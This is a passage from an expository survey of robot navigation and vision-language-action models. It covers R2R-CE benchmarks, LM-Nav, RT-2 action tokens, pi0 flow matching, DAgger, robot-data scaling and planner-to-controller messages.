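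The usual benchmark for following directions is Room-to-Room, or R2R. In the original version, as Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots*, the agent teleports between fixed viewpoints, so it can't hit a wall or get stuck in a doorway. The continuous version, R2R-CE, requires actual movement. A typical agent can go forward 25 cm, turn 15 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. A second measure also takes the length of the route into account:

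$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i, l_i)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $l_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. A success that takes 12.5 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres counts as 0.8.

R2R-CE is a weak test of collision avoidance. According to *SC²-WM* (2026), the simulated robot has a radius of only 10 cm and is allowed to slide along obstacles. RxR-CE, a related benchmark with longer instructions, uses a radius of 18 cm and forbids sliding.

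### A language model that only picks the landmarks

Shah and colleagues' LM-Nav gives the language model the smallest role. Its wheeled robot follows written directions outdoors as follows:

1. A person drives the robot around the area once while it records images and GPS positions.
2. A navigation network called ViNG estimates how many time steps it would take to get from one image's location to another's. The program uses these estimates to connect the images into a graph.
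3. GPT-3 turns the directions into an ordered list of landmarks, such as "white building, white truck, stop sign".
4. CLIP scores how well each landmark matches each image.
5. A search algorithm finds the best route through the graph.
6. ViNG drives the robot from image to image along that route.

The search maximizes

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m(v_{t_i}, \ell_i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{j} D(v_j, v_{j+1}),$$

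where $m(v_{t_i}, \ell_i)$ is CLIP's score for landmark $\ell_i$ at the image chosen for it, $D$ is ViNG's estimate of the travel time between neighbouring images, and $\alpha$ sets the cost of travel. The chosen images must come in the same order as the landmarks. Suppose two stop signs match with scores of 24.0 and 23.5, the first is 300 time steps away, the second is 60 away, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Their totals are 21.0 and 22.9, so the robot goes to the nearer sign even though its picture is a slightly worse match. (The numbers are invented.) When the team left out travel time, the share of correct plans in the larger of two test areas fell from 80% to 20%.

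LM-Nav followed 80% of 20 instructions in real outdoor areas, with goals up to 800 metres away. The team then replaced ViNG with GPS and a controller that drove straight towards each point. In the smaller area, the plans were correct as often as before, but overall success fell from 80% to 23% because the robot ran into trees and curbs.

Neither GPT-3 nor CLIP had any training in navigation, but ViNG had learned from recordings of this type of robot. Those recordings needed no written descriptions, so they were far easier to collect than routes paired with instructions. The robot receives only the landmarks, however, so "drive past the dog very slowly" has the same effect as "drive past the dog". Picking out landmarks was the easy part. GPT-3 got all 20 lists right, and even a simple program that extracted noun phrases scored 88%.

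### A model trained to navigate

A second design fine-tunes a vision-language model on navigation episodes so that it outputs movements itself. An early system of this type, NaVid, reached 37% on R2R-CE in 2024, and NaVILA, a system for legged robots, reached 54% in 2025. *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) reports 77.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

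The model receives the instruction and the images from a single camera. About once every two seconds, it points to the pixel where the robot should go next and gives the direction the robot should face on arrival. If the next place is out of view, for instance behind the robot, the model gives a distance and an angle instead. A much smaller network, with 121 million parameters, turns the target into a path for the next second and updates that path ten times a second. A conventional controller then sends motor commands 100 times a second. Because a pixel target doesn't depend on the robot's size or the exact camera, the same two networks could run on two quite different robots.

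All the training took place in simulation, on 2.4 million routes through 350,000 scenes. This is more than 400 times the 5,611 routes in R2R-CE. The model first learned to imitate the shortest routes. These never include a wrong turn, so the model couldn't learn from them how to recover from one. The team therefore added reinforcement learning on 35,000 tasks that the model often failed, with a penalty for its final distance from the goal. This raised the success rate from 73.4% to 77.4%. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports a similar gain of 5 points over imitation alone on RxR-CE, for a model that is much less accurate overall.

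In the benchmark runs, however, the simulator's path-finding code moved the robot between the points the model chose. The 77.4% therefore measures how well the model chooses where to go and when to stop, not how well the smaller network avoids furniture.

### A general model with no navigation training

In the third design, software sends camera images to a general model and prompts it to decide what to do. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra this way on 50 R2R-CE episodes. The agent starts by looking in 12 directions and afterwards receives only the view ahead, with distances. The software uses separate prompts to have the model plan the route, judge its progress, propose an action and decide whether it has arrived. Ordinary code stores earlier images, actions and judgements and selects which to include in each request. The code also blocks forward movement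 if there is too little room ahead or if the same direction has already failed.

The system succeeded in 26 of the 50 episodes, or 52%. With so few episodes, the true rate could plausibly be from 38% to 66%. Only 18 of the successes ended with a stop that the software accepted. In the other eight, the agent ran out of steps when it happened to be within 3 metres of the goal.

The model's assessment of the situation was often better than the agent's movements suggest. In one episode, its output correctly stated that the agent had finished a turn but had not yet gone through a doorway. The agent kept turning on the spot because the code blocked forward moves, at one point due to an earlier failure in that direction and later due to a sensor reading of only 20 cm of free space. In another episode, the agent ran out of steps 68 cm from the goal while the model was still outputting forward moves.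 Some of the model's judgements were quite sophisticated, such as proposing a short step forward to see what was behind an open door.

This caution makes navigation slow. Dai and colleagues counted 9,208 model responses, which took 22.6 hours in total, or about 27 minutes of model time per episode, for paths that averaged 9 metres.

### Comparing scores on R2R-CE

LM-Nav has no score on this benchmark because its robot worked outdoors. The table compares the other two designs, mostly using figures that Dai and colleagues collected. All the routes are in homes that the fine-tuned models had not been trained on.

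| System | Fine-tuned on navigation | Episodes | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid (2024) | yes | 1,839 | 37% | 36% |
| NaVILA (2025) | yes | 1,839 | 54% | 49% |
| Robostral Navigate (2026) | yes, 2.4 million routes | full set | 77% | 74% |
| Open-Nav with GPT-4 | no | 100 | 19% | 16% |
| C²Nav with GPT-5.5 | no | 100 | 44% | 29% |
| AgenticNav with GPT-5.5 | no | 100 | 55% | 48% |
| HSGM | no | 1,839 | 48% | 33% |
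| GPT-6 Astra | no | 50 | 52% | 49% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Most of the systems without fine-tuning were tested on only a sample of the episodes, and several of them received views in all directions, while the fine-tuned models had a single forward camera. Dai and colleagues also say they did not keep their 50 episodes separate during development. On the full set, *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) lists 42% for VLN-Zero, another system without fine-tuning, in the same range as HSGM.

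Still, general models have improved from about half of NaVid's success rate to roughly NaVILA's, while the best fine-tuned model has moved further ahead. An 8-billion-parameter model beats GPT-6 Astra by about 25 points.

Much of the progress without fine-tuning came from the software around the model. On the same pool of 100 episodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 23% of the time with the Open-Nav software and 49% with AgenticNav. Changing the model while keeping Open-Nav made less difference. GPT-4 succeeded 19% of the time, and the much newer Gemini 3 Flash 32%. *C²Nav* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) limits the model's role the most. The model never gives a distance or an angle, and only compares options that the controller has already checked. Even an open model with 8 billion parameters reached 31% this way.

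### Steering a robot vacuum around an office

Success in a simulator could overstate what general models can do in a real building, where people move about and ask for things. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had six models control a small robot built on a robot vacuum base. The robot came with software for mapping, localization and obstacle avoidance. A model could drive or turn the robot, take photographs, view the map, send the robot to a point on it, and exchange messages with people.

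Andon Labs tested how well language models could control a robot to deliver butter in an office. The team divided the job into five smaller tasks and one complete delivery, and each model tried each task five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Three people who steered the robot through the same tools, without knowing the layout or the tasks beforehand, averaged 95%.

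Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind tuned for robotics, scored 27%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this tuning doesn't improve results on their benchmark. The evidence for that is thin, since the difference between 40% and 27% is 12 versus 8 successes in 30 attempts each. The tuned model also responds about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have been built on that model.

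The average also mixes navigation with social judgement. No model noticed that a person had left the place marked on the map, and only 10% of attempts included waiting for someone to confirm they had taken the butter. By contrast, three of the models found the delivered packages by the entrance every time.

The most direct test of route planning limited each movement to 4 metres, so the model had to divide a long trip into stages. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 60% of attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 40% and GPT-5 in none. The researchers attributed Claude's score to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even when walls were in the way, and after enough failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around the corner. Claude also became disoriented while inspecting packages. It turned 45 degrees right, then 90 degrees left twice, and gave up. In other trials,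 a model drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while approaching to photograph them.

All six models date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how models from December 2026 would perform. The failures are still informative because the robot already had working localization and obstacle avoidance. The models had a map with a grid but could not reliably use it to plan a path around a wall.

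### What navigation data still adds

A language model no longer needs to be fine-tuned before it can navigate. GPT-6 Astra, with no navigation-specific fine-tuning, did better on the 50 episodes it was tested on than NaVid did on the full set after such training. Fine-tuning is still worthwhile for robots that must follow directions reliably, and the benchmark figures give some idea of where it helps.

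Most of the difference between the two systems is in finding the way. Mistral's model came within 3 metres of the goal at some point in 81% of episodes, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra. Training also seems to help with stopping. When Mistral's model reached the area around the goal, it ended the episode there 95% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-6 Astra's system, or 58% if only accepted stops count. Part of that gap may be due to the software's strict checks and 100-step limit, and better software might close that part without any training.

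Specialized training also lets a small model work quickly, choosing a new target every two seconds. Training the same model for other robot tasks may reduce its accuracy. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a single model for both robot arms and navigation that scored 57.5% on R2R-CE, well below Mistral's specialist model.

Navigation data helps least with reading the instruction and recognizing ordinary landmarks, as LM-Nav's results suggested in 2022. Localization depends more on a good map and sensors than on examples of people following directions.

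Collision avoidance is harder to judge from these benchmarks because the simulator or ordinary code handled much of it. On open floor with a reliable distance sensor, calculated rules may be enough. On rougher ground a trained policy can help a lot, since Shah and colleagues' robot began hitting trees and curbs after they removed ViNG. A legged robot like the one Berman and colleagues used also relies on a trained controller just to walk.

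## Training a vision-language model on robot data

Since 2023, developers have often built controllers for robot arms the way Google built RT-2, by fine-tuning a vision-language model on robot recordings. The resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movement commands, either alongside text or instead of it. VLAs are good evidence of what domain data contributes.

### The case for robot data

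Text rarely records forces or joint angles. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) argue in *π0* that language and vision-language models learn about physical interaction only from abstract descriptions. They conclude that a model as versatile as a person in the physical world will have to learn from robot data.

Robot recordings fill only part of this gap, because they contain camera images, joint angles and commands but often no force readings. π0, the VLA that Black and colleagues built at Physical Intelligence, receives no force readings. This may be one reason its successor, π0.5, was bad at inserting plugs and keys until Parés-Morlans and colleagues changed its training and added a force sensor.

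The same command also requires different movements on different robots. At each step, one of the single arms in π0's training data needs seven numbers, a pair of arms needs 14, and a pair of arms on a base that can roll in any direction needs 17. Even arms with the same number of joints may have links of different lengths, so the same joint angles put their grippers in different places. These differences are a good reason not to expect a general model to output correct joint angles for an unfamiliar robot. They are a weaker reason to doubt that it can output gripper poses, because inverse kinematics can calculate the joint angles for any arm that can reach the pose.

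### Why small errors grow

Another argument for robot data concerns recovery from mistakes. A policy that imitates demonstrations learns what to do in the states a skilled demonstrator reaches. If it moves the gripper 2 cm too far to the left, its next action is more likely to be wrong too, because the demonstrator rarely made that mistake and few recordings show how to correct it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get, starting from a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task and $\epsilon$ the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in the states the demonstrator visits. If each step costs at most 1, the policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

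$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. The square arises because the chance of making a first mistake somewhere in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

For example, suppose the policy makes its first mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and gets every later step wrong. On average, it takes about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. The formula gives a worst case that some problems reach, but many robot errors are harmless or easy to correct.

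Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect corrections in the states that the policy itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on all of them, and go back to step 2.

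Now let $\epsilon$ be the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of $u = 3$, a task of $T = 200$ steps with an error rate of 0.001 has an expected extra cost of at most 0.6. When mistakes are easy to undo, this bound grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. If the robot drops a glass, no expert can recover, so $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the bound grows with the square again.

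Ross and colleagues tested their method on video games, and robot companies now use versions of it. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a VLA from the Chinese company Meituan for robots that work at a table. Its developers first trained it, and π0.5 for comparison, on 400 successful demonstrations of folding a garment. Neither model folded the garment within the two-minute limit in any of its 30 trials. The team then added the human-controlled parts of 400 episodes in which a person took over whenever the robot stalled or went wrong. Both models improved substantially, but some of the gain may have come simply from having more data, since the corrections doubled the number of episodes.

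For plugging in an Ethernet cable, the team also trained the model on the policy's mistakes. When the robot was about to fail, the operator returned it to an earlier position and showed it a better continuation. The model learned to tell bad continuations from good ones, and its predictions at run time were pushed away from the bad ones. This method succeeded in 21 of 30 trials (70%), compared with 18 of 30 (60%) for a more complicated method that learned to estimate how promising each state was. With so few trials, the two methods may well be equally good.

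Compounding error is a strong reason to collect the right kind of robot data when training by imitation, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model needs that training. A general model that chooses gripper positions from its knowledge of images and geometry may also reach unfamiliar states, but it does not depend on staying close to a demonstrator's path.

### RT-2 and movements written as tokens

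*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model". It expresses movements in the same form as text, so that a vision-language model can learn them without any new parts. Each RT-2 command consists of eight whole numbers. One indicates whether to end the episode, and the other seven give the change in the gripper's position, the change in its rotation and how far it extends its fingers. RT-2 divides the range of each of these seven quantities into 256 equal bins and uses the bin number as a token.

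If a position can change by up to 5 cm in either direction, the range is 10 cm and each bin is about 0.4 mm wide. An example from the newsletter Understanding AI is the command "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". With that assumed range, it would mean the following:

| Number | Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | end of episode | keep going |
| 128 | change in x | almost 0 |
| 91 | change in y | −1.4 cm |
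| 241 | change in z | +4.4 cm |
| 5, 101, 127 | changes in rotation about three axes | depends on the range of angles |
| 217 | gripper extension | 85% of its range |

Each training example consists of a camera image, a question such as "What action should the robot take to pick up the can?", and the recorded movement as the answer. The model learns to predict the eight tokens the same way it learns to predict the next words of a caption. When the model controls a robot, the software restricts its output to valid action tokens. The arm then moves a few centimetres at most before the model receives a new image.

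People steered 13 robots over 17 months to collect RT-2's roughly 130,000 demonstrations. The main web dataset for the underlying models contained a billion image-text pairs. To find out what each kind of data contributed, Brohan and colleagues trained versions of RT-2 in three ways and tested them on objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot data. One of these methods, "co-fine-tuning", continues training on web data alongside the robot data.

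| Parameters | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | from scratch | 9% |
| 5 billion | fine-tuning on robot data | 42% |
| 5 billion | co-fine-tuning | 44% |
| 55 billion | fine-tuning on robot data | 52% |
| 55 billion | co-fine-tuning | 63% |

The 9% underestimates what robot data can teach without pretraining, because 130,000 demonstrations are too few for a network of that size. Google's earlier RT-1, which had only 35 million parameters and no pretrained vision-language model, learned from the same robot data and succeeded on 32% of unfamiliar tasks. On tasks it had been trained for, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time and the largest RT-2 91%. Web pretraining therefore made little difference on familiar tasks but roughly doubled success on unfamiliar ones.

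Pretraining also allowed RT-2 to follow commands that used concepts missing from the robot data, such as "move coke can to taylor swift", with her photograph on the table. On a set of such commands, the largest RT-2 averaged 60%, compared with 17% for RT-1. Pretraining didn't add new movements, however. RT-2 did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding, and Brohan and colleagues conclude that its physical skills were limited to those in the robot data. This is probably the best early evidence for the 2022 judgement, at least for models of that generation.

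### From tokens to chunks of movement

The largest version of RT-2 had to run in a data centre and produced one to three commands a second, too few for smooth movement. The 5-billion-parameter version produced about five, while a robot should ideally get about 50, according to Understanding AI. At eight tokens per command, a model would have to generate 400 tokens a second to reach that rate for one arm, and more for two.

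π0 avoids this by predicting 50 future actions at once, a sequence known as an action chunk. It consists of PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and a new network with 300 million parameters that produces the movements. This second network outputs continuous numbers, so it isn't limited to 256 values per dimension. It learns by a method called flow matching, in which a network gradually turns random numbers into a movement.

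During training, the program takes a recorded chunk $A$ and a chunk of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and mixes them:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture and the observation $o$, which includes the images, the instruction and the joint angles. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording by minimizing

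$$\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \epsilon)\rVert^2.$$

To control a robot, the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps in the direction that the network predicts:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^\tau + 0.1\,v_\theta(A^\tau, o).$$

Suppose one number in the recorded chunk is 20 and the corresponding noise is −10. Halfway between them, the mixture is 5 and the correct direction is 30. Following that direction for the remaining half adds 15, which gives 20.

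Starting from noise is useful when several movements would work. If half the demonstrations pass a jar on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimize squared error will learn the average path, which hits the jar. With flow matching, some starting points lead to the left path and others to the right. Tokens can also represent both paths, so the main advantages of π0's method over tokens are speed and finer resolution.

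On a consumer graphics card, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to process three camera images and produce a chunk of 50 actions. The ten flow-matching steps take only 27 of those milliseconds, because the model processes the images once and reuses the result. A robot that runs at 50 commands a second carries out 25 of the actions in half a second and then gets a new chunk. New images don't affect its movement during that half second, so a cup sliding at 20 cm a second would travel 10 cm before the arm could begin to correct.

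*Meituan-Robotics-0* describes a way to update the robot's actions more often. The model predicts a new chunk of actions about three times a second while the arm carries out 30 commands a second. The software discards actions that are already out of date and, where the old and new chunks overlap, shifts gradually from the old to the new. Black and colleagues had tried a different way of combining overlapping chunks, but it made π0 perform worse.

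Black and colleagues compared π0 with a token-based model by training OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, on the same mixture of data. π0 did far better on all five test tasks, such as folding a shirt and clearing a table, even when trained for no more steps than OpenVLA. A much smaller version of π0 without a pretrained vision-language model also beat OpenVLA. Black and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's weaker results to its lack of action chunks. But the two models also represent actions differently, OpenVLA as tokens and π0 as continuous values, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

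Tokens are still useful in training. Meituan's model first learns compressed tokens that stand for whole chunks of actions, so it can train on robot data and ordinary image questions in the same way. The developers then replace the tokens with flow matching because compression loses some precision.

### How much data, and how much it helps

The amount of robot data has grown considerably since RT-2, though developers count it in different ways. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes one of the larger collections, with 1.8 million episodes averaging 41 seconds each. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about ten years to record it.

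| Model | Recordings of robots | Types of robot | Other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (2023) | about 130,000 demonstrations | 1 | – |
| π0 (2024) | about 10,000 hours, plus open datasets | 7 in the company's own data | – |
| GigaBrain-0.7 (2026) | 20,536 hours | 16 | 8,252 hours of people handling objects |
| Meituan-Robotics-0 (2026) | 10,765 hours | 12, including simulated data | 4,295 hours of simulation |

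The number of hours in a robot dataset is, alone, a poor guide to its quality. Before training, Meituan's team removed damaged video, stretches in which the robot stood still, and recordings in which the joint angles didn't match the gripper's logged position. They also had to convert every robot's movements to a common format.

More data probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. Meituan's developers list training hours next to success rates on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Their model used about 13,600 hours and succeeded 15.7% of the time. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 used over 100,000 hours, mostly of people demonstrating with hand-held devices, and succeeded 13.9% of the time. These results don't show that extra data is useless, because Meituan's lead comes almost entirely from tasks that require memory, where its model scored 39% to Xiaomi's 7%. The team had given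 its model a record of earlier movements and an image of the initial scene for this test. Xiaomi's model did better on precision, by 19% to 11%, and on long tasks, by 24% to 14%.

Another model, Rex-M1 Preview, started from Xiaomi's trained model and reached 27.4%. The two share the same initial training data, so the difference must come from later training or design changes. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train one model on different amounts of it and keep everything else the same.

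Large-scale robot training seems to reduce the data that a new task requires. Black and colleagues fine-tuned π0 to put a plastic container in a microwave, which was not in its earlier robot data. With one hour of demonstrations, π0 did significantly better than the other methods, but with five hours it did about the same. Pretraining helped most when the new task resembled the old ones. Simple tasks needed about five hours of data, while the hardest needed 100 or more.

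The value of corrections also varied by task. In Meituan's experiments, garment folding and placing lettered blocks improved quickly as the team added corrections, then levelled off. Success at plugging in the Ethernet cable was still rising when the team stopped.

### New rooms and new robots

VLAs can work in rooms missing from their training data, but much less reliably. The largest RT-2 succeeded at 91% of familiar tasks, 63% of tasks at an unfamiliar kitchen sink and 35% at an office desk with monitors and stationery. RT-1 succeeded at only 26% at the sink and 14% at the desk, so web pretraining helped considerably.

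Benchmark scores can hide this problem. Meituan's model achieved 93.6% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks, and did as well in scenes with varied lighting, clutter and table heights as in plain ones. But its developers had fine-tuned it on 550 demonstrations of each task, most of them with the same kinds of variation. The model succeeded only 3.8% of the time on the part of RoboDojo that tests unfamiliar instructions. When told to align some blocks, it sometimes grasped the box instead, apparently repeating a movement it had learned for other tasks.

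A few months after RT-2, Google and other laboratories pooled recordings from many kinds of robot for a project called RT-X. Understanding AI reports that robots got better at a task when the training data included other robots doing it. To combine such data, a model needs a common format for actions. π0 always outputs 18 numbers, enough for the most complex robot in its data, with zeros in the unused places for simpler robots. Meituan's team instead converts all movements to gripper poses in a shared coordinate system, so that moving forward 5 cm looks the same whichever arm does it.

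None of this shows that a VLA can control an entirely new kind of robot without data from it, though the evidence is much stronger for robots already in the data. A common format removes some differences between robot bodies, but camera positions, grippers and delays still vary.

### What fine-tuning on actions can weaken

Training a vision-language model on movements changes the same weights that store its knowledge of things like Taylor Swift and strawberries. If every new example asks for a movement, training does not penalize the model for getting worse at everything else. Dang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *RynnBrain* that models trained mainly on action data often lose the broad abilities of the vision-language models they came from. They use this claim to motivate their own model, so a measurement from another source would be better evidence.

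Keeping web data in RT-2's training mixture raised the 55-billion-parameter version's success on unfamiliar cases from 52% to 63%, which Brohan and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting less. For the smaller version, the average rose by only 2 points, and success on the harder unfamiliar backgrounds fell from 50% to 29%. These figures measure robot tasks, so they show only indirectly what happened to the model's general knowledge.

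Developers now commonly mix in other data to limit the loss. Dang and colleagues trained RynnBrain, a model for understanding scenes and planning, on 19.9 million examples, including 4.8 million general image and video examples. They report that it stayed competitive at general visual understanding. A version trained to output actions also beat fine-tuned π0.5 models at grasping in complicated scenes.

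The kind of extra data also matters. Meituan's team tested eight kinds on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot has to complete up to five tasks in a row. Their test model completed an average of 3.83 tasks without extra data, 4.10 with added examples that marked where to touch an object, and 4.08 with added descriptions of the scene. Training it to predict the next subtask had almost no effect, at 3.85.

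A VLA may also keep its understanding of language but make little use of it. In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to use written plans or subtasks along with the camera images, and found that the part of the network that produces movements put little attention weight on the text. Attention is only a rough indication of what affects a network's output. A plausible explanation, though, is that the model could usually predict the recorded movement from the image and instruction alone, so it didn't need the plan.

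### Adding reasons to old demonstrations

Puthumanaillam and colleagues addressed this by giving the model text that is more informative about the next movement. Their method, ARC, needs no new demonstrations. They started from DROID, an open collection of robot recordings, and had a vision-language model write explanations for selected moments in about 75,000 episodes, producing 1.2 million labelled frames.

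Each explanation covers the current state, why it matters, what it could lead to, the change the robot should make, the action that would achieve it, what to avoid, and how much of the task is complete. In an invented example with a cup behind a jar, the explanation might read, "The jar blocks the cup, so reaching now would knock the jar over. Lift the jar and move it left to clear the way. Don't tip the cup. The cup still has to be fetched." A subtask alone, such as "pick up the jar", would leave out the reason and the intended result.

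The team then fine-tuned π0.5 to predict the recorded movements from the images, the instruction and the explanation. At first, contradictory explanations hardly changed the model's movements, so the team replaced about 5% of the explanations with false ones and penalized the model if it still predicted the recorded movement. Training the whole model worked better than training only the part that outputs movements.

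On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark for which π0.5 had no specific training, the results depended on how clearly the instructions were worded:

| Instructions | π0.5 | π0.5 with ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 15.2% | 45.1% |
| Default | 28.0% | 45.3% |
| Specific | 28.1% | 45.0% |

With ARC, vague instructions no longer lowered success. The recipe also raised the success rate of Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a model that predicts future images as well as actions, from 36.8% to 48.8% on the default instructions. The project page for *ARC* reports that π0.5's success rate on 28 real-robot tasks rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. Those tasks came from a set the team had designed to require reasoning, such as exploring the scene or leaving certain objects alone, so a gain that large is unlikely on ordinary pick-and-place tasks.

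π0.5 doesn't write the explanations itself when it controls the robot, even though it can already choose its own subtasks before moving. A separate general vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by default, writes them from the current camera images. In one recorded trial it updated them about once a second while the robot received 15 commands a second. Puthumanaillam and colleagues chose this arrangement because the language parts of the robot models were less reliable at writing explanations than at using them. The comparison is therefore between π0.5 alone and a retrained π0.5 with a much larger model to help it. Replacing the helper with other vision-language models made little difference.

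Even so, the original π0.5 must have failed many tasks for some reason other than a shortage of demonstrations, because the robot recordings were the same. It probably often had a suitable movement available and chose the wrong one, and collecting more demonstrations would be an expensive way to fix that. The remaining failures, more than half of the attempts on RoboLab-120, may have different causes. General-purpose models now outscore VLAs on some tests, which makes it less obvious that fine-tuning on robot data is the best way to address these failures.

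## What passes from planner to controller

Many robots now pair a large, slow model with a smaller one that produces the movements, as π0.5 with ARC does. These systems differ mainly in the message the large model sends to the smaller one. It may be a short sentence, a path drawn on a camera image, a gripper pose, or a list of numbers that people can't interpret.

Let $\ell$ be a person's request, $o$ the observation the planner starts from, $o'$ a newer observation and $m$ the message. The planner produces the message, and the controller turns it into an action chunk $A$:

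$$m \sim p_{\text{plan}}(m \mid o, \ell), \qquad A \sim p_{\text{control}}(A \mid o', m).$$

The message $m$ must include everything about the request that the controller can't infer from its own images. Some controllers also receive the request $\ell$ directly, so they rely less on $m$.

### Messages in words

Most planners send the controller a short instruction. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Physical Intelligence for requests such as "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich? I'm allergic to pickles". The planner uses the request and the camera images to produce an instruction such as "pick up one slice of bread". The controller, a version of π0, receives this instruction instead of the request.

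Both models started as the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, but the team trained them separately. People steered robots through whole tasks, and the team cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds, each with a label such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The controller learned the movements that went with each label. The planner had to learn which requests should lead to each label, but the recordings didn't contain such requests. The team therefore gave a larger vision-language model the images and the label, and had it invent a request that could have come before, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?"

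Like "grab cup", these instructions leave the grasp, force and speed to the controller. Shi and colleagues also point out that each model's only information about what the other can do comes from the training examples.

A single model can do both jobs. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model that first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces movements for it:

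$$p(A, m \mid o, \ell) = p(A \mid o, m)\; p(m \mid o, \ell).$$

The first factor doesn't contain $\ell$, so the original request affects the movements only through the subtask. Fifty times a second, the model sends target positions for the arms and target speeds for the wheels. Simple controllers follow these targets, with no path planning or collision detection in between.

The team labelled the subtasks in its recordings by hand. It also collected demonstrations in which experts told a robot with an already trained controller what to do, one subtask at a time, without steering it. These spoken demonstrations made up only about 11% of the subtask examples for mobile robots, but leaving them out made the robot significantly worse.

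Google DeepMind uses separate models for planning and control. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a reasoning model sends each step in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which can write out smaller steps before moving the robot. The newer Gemini Robotics ER 2 also calls separate controllers. This separation lets developers replace either model without retraining the other, as long as the controller can follow the planner's instructions.

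Words can describe the movement itself. In *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a robot model predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward" before each action. Pouring a cup and picking up a can involve the same motions until the gripper has hold of the object, so a model that learns in terms of motions can use recordings of one task to learn the other.

Software generated the movement labels automatically. It compared successive robot positions, dropped the small changes and named the rest in order of size, for example "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 phrases. At every step, one model with 55 billion parameters predicts the phrase from the image and the task, and then the action from the image, the task and the phrase. It outperformed RT-2 by 15% on a varied set of tasks. When people corrected the phrases during a task, for example by replacing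 "forward" with "left", success was nearly perfect.

The phrase "move arm forward" doesn't specify the speed or the exact direction, so the model has to infer them from the scene. A more precise phrase such as "move arm forward slowly" would make the action easier to choose, but Belkhale and colleagues note that the phrase itself would be harder to predict.

A planner that works in words can also keep notes on things the current image doesn't show. For example, a radio may look the same before and after someone presses its button. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026), the planner updates a short written summary of the finished steps and then chooses the next subtask. In a simulated task, π0.5 without the summary picked up a radio and went straight on to putting it down. With the summary, the planner correctly chose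 to press the button next. The share of completed stages rose from 30% to 40% in this task and from 42% to 64% in sorting a package. But the robot managed to press the button only 10% of the time, up from zero, because knowing the next step doesn't help it place its finger on the button.

### Messages in coordinates

A planner can be more exact about places if it sends numbers. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *HAMSTER*, fine-tuned a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters to draw a path for the gripper on the camera image. The path is a list of points

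$$(x_t,\; y_t,\; \text{gripper open or closed}),$$

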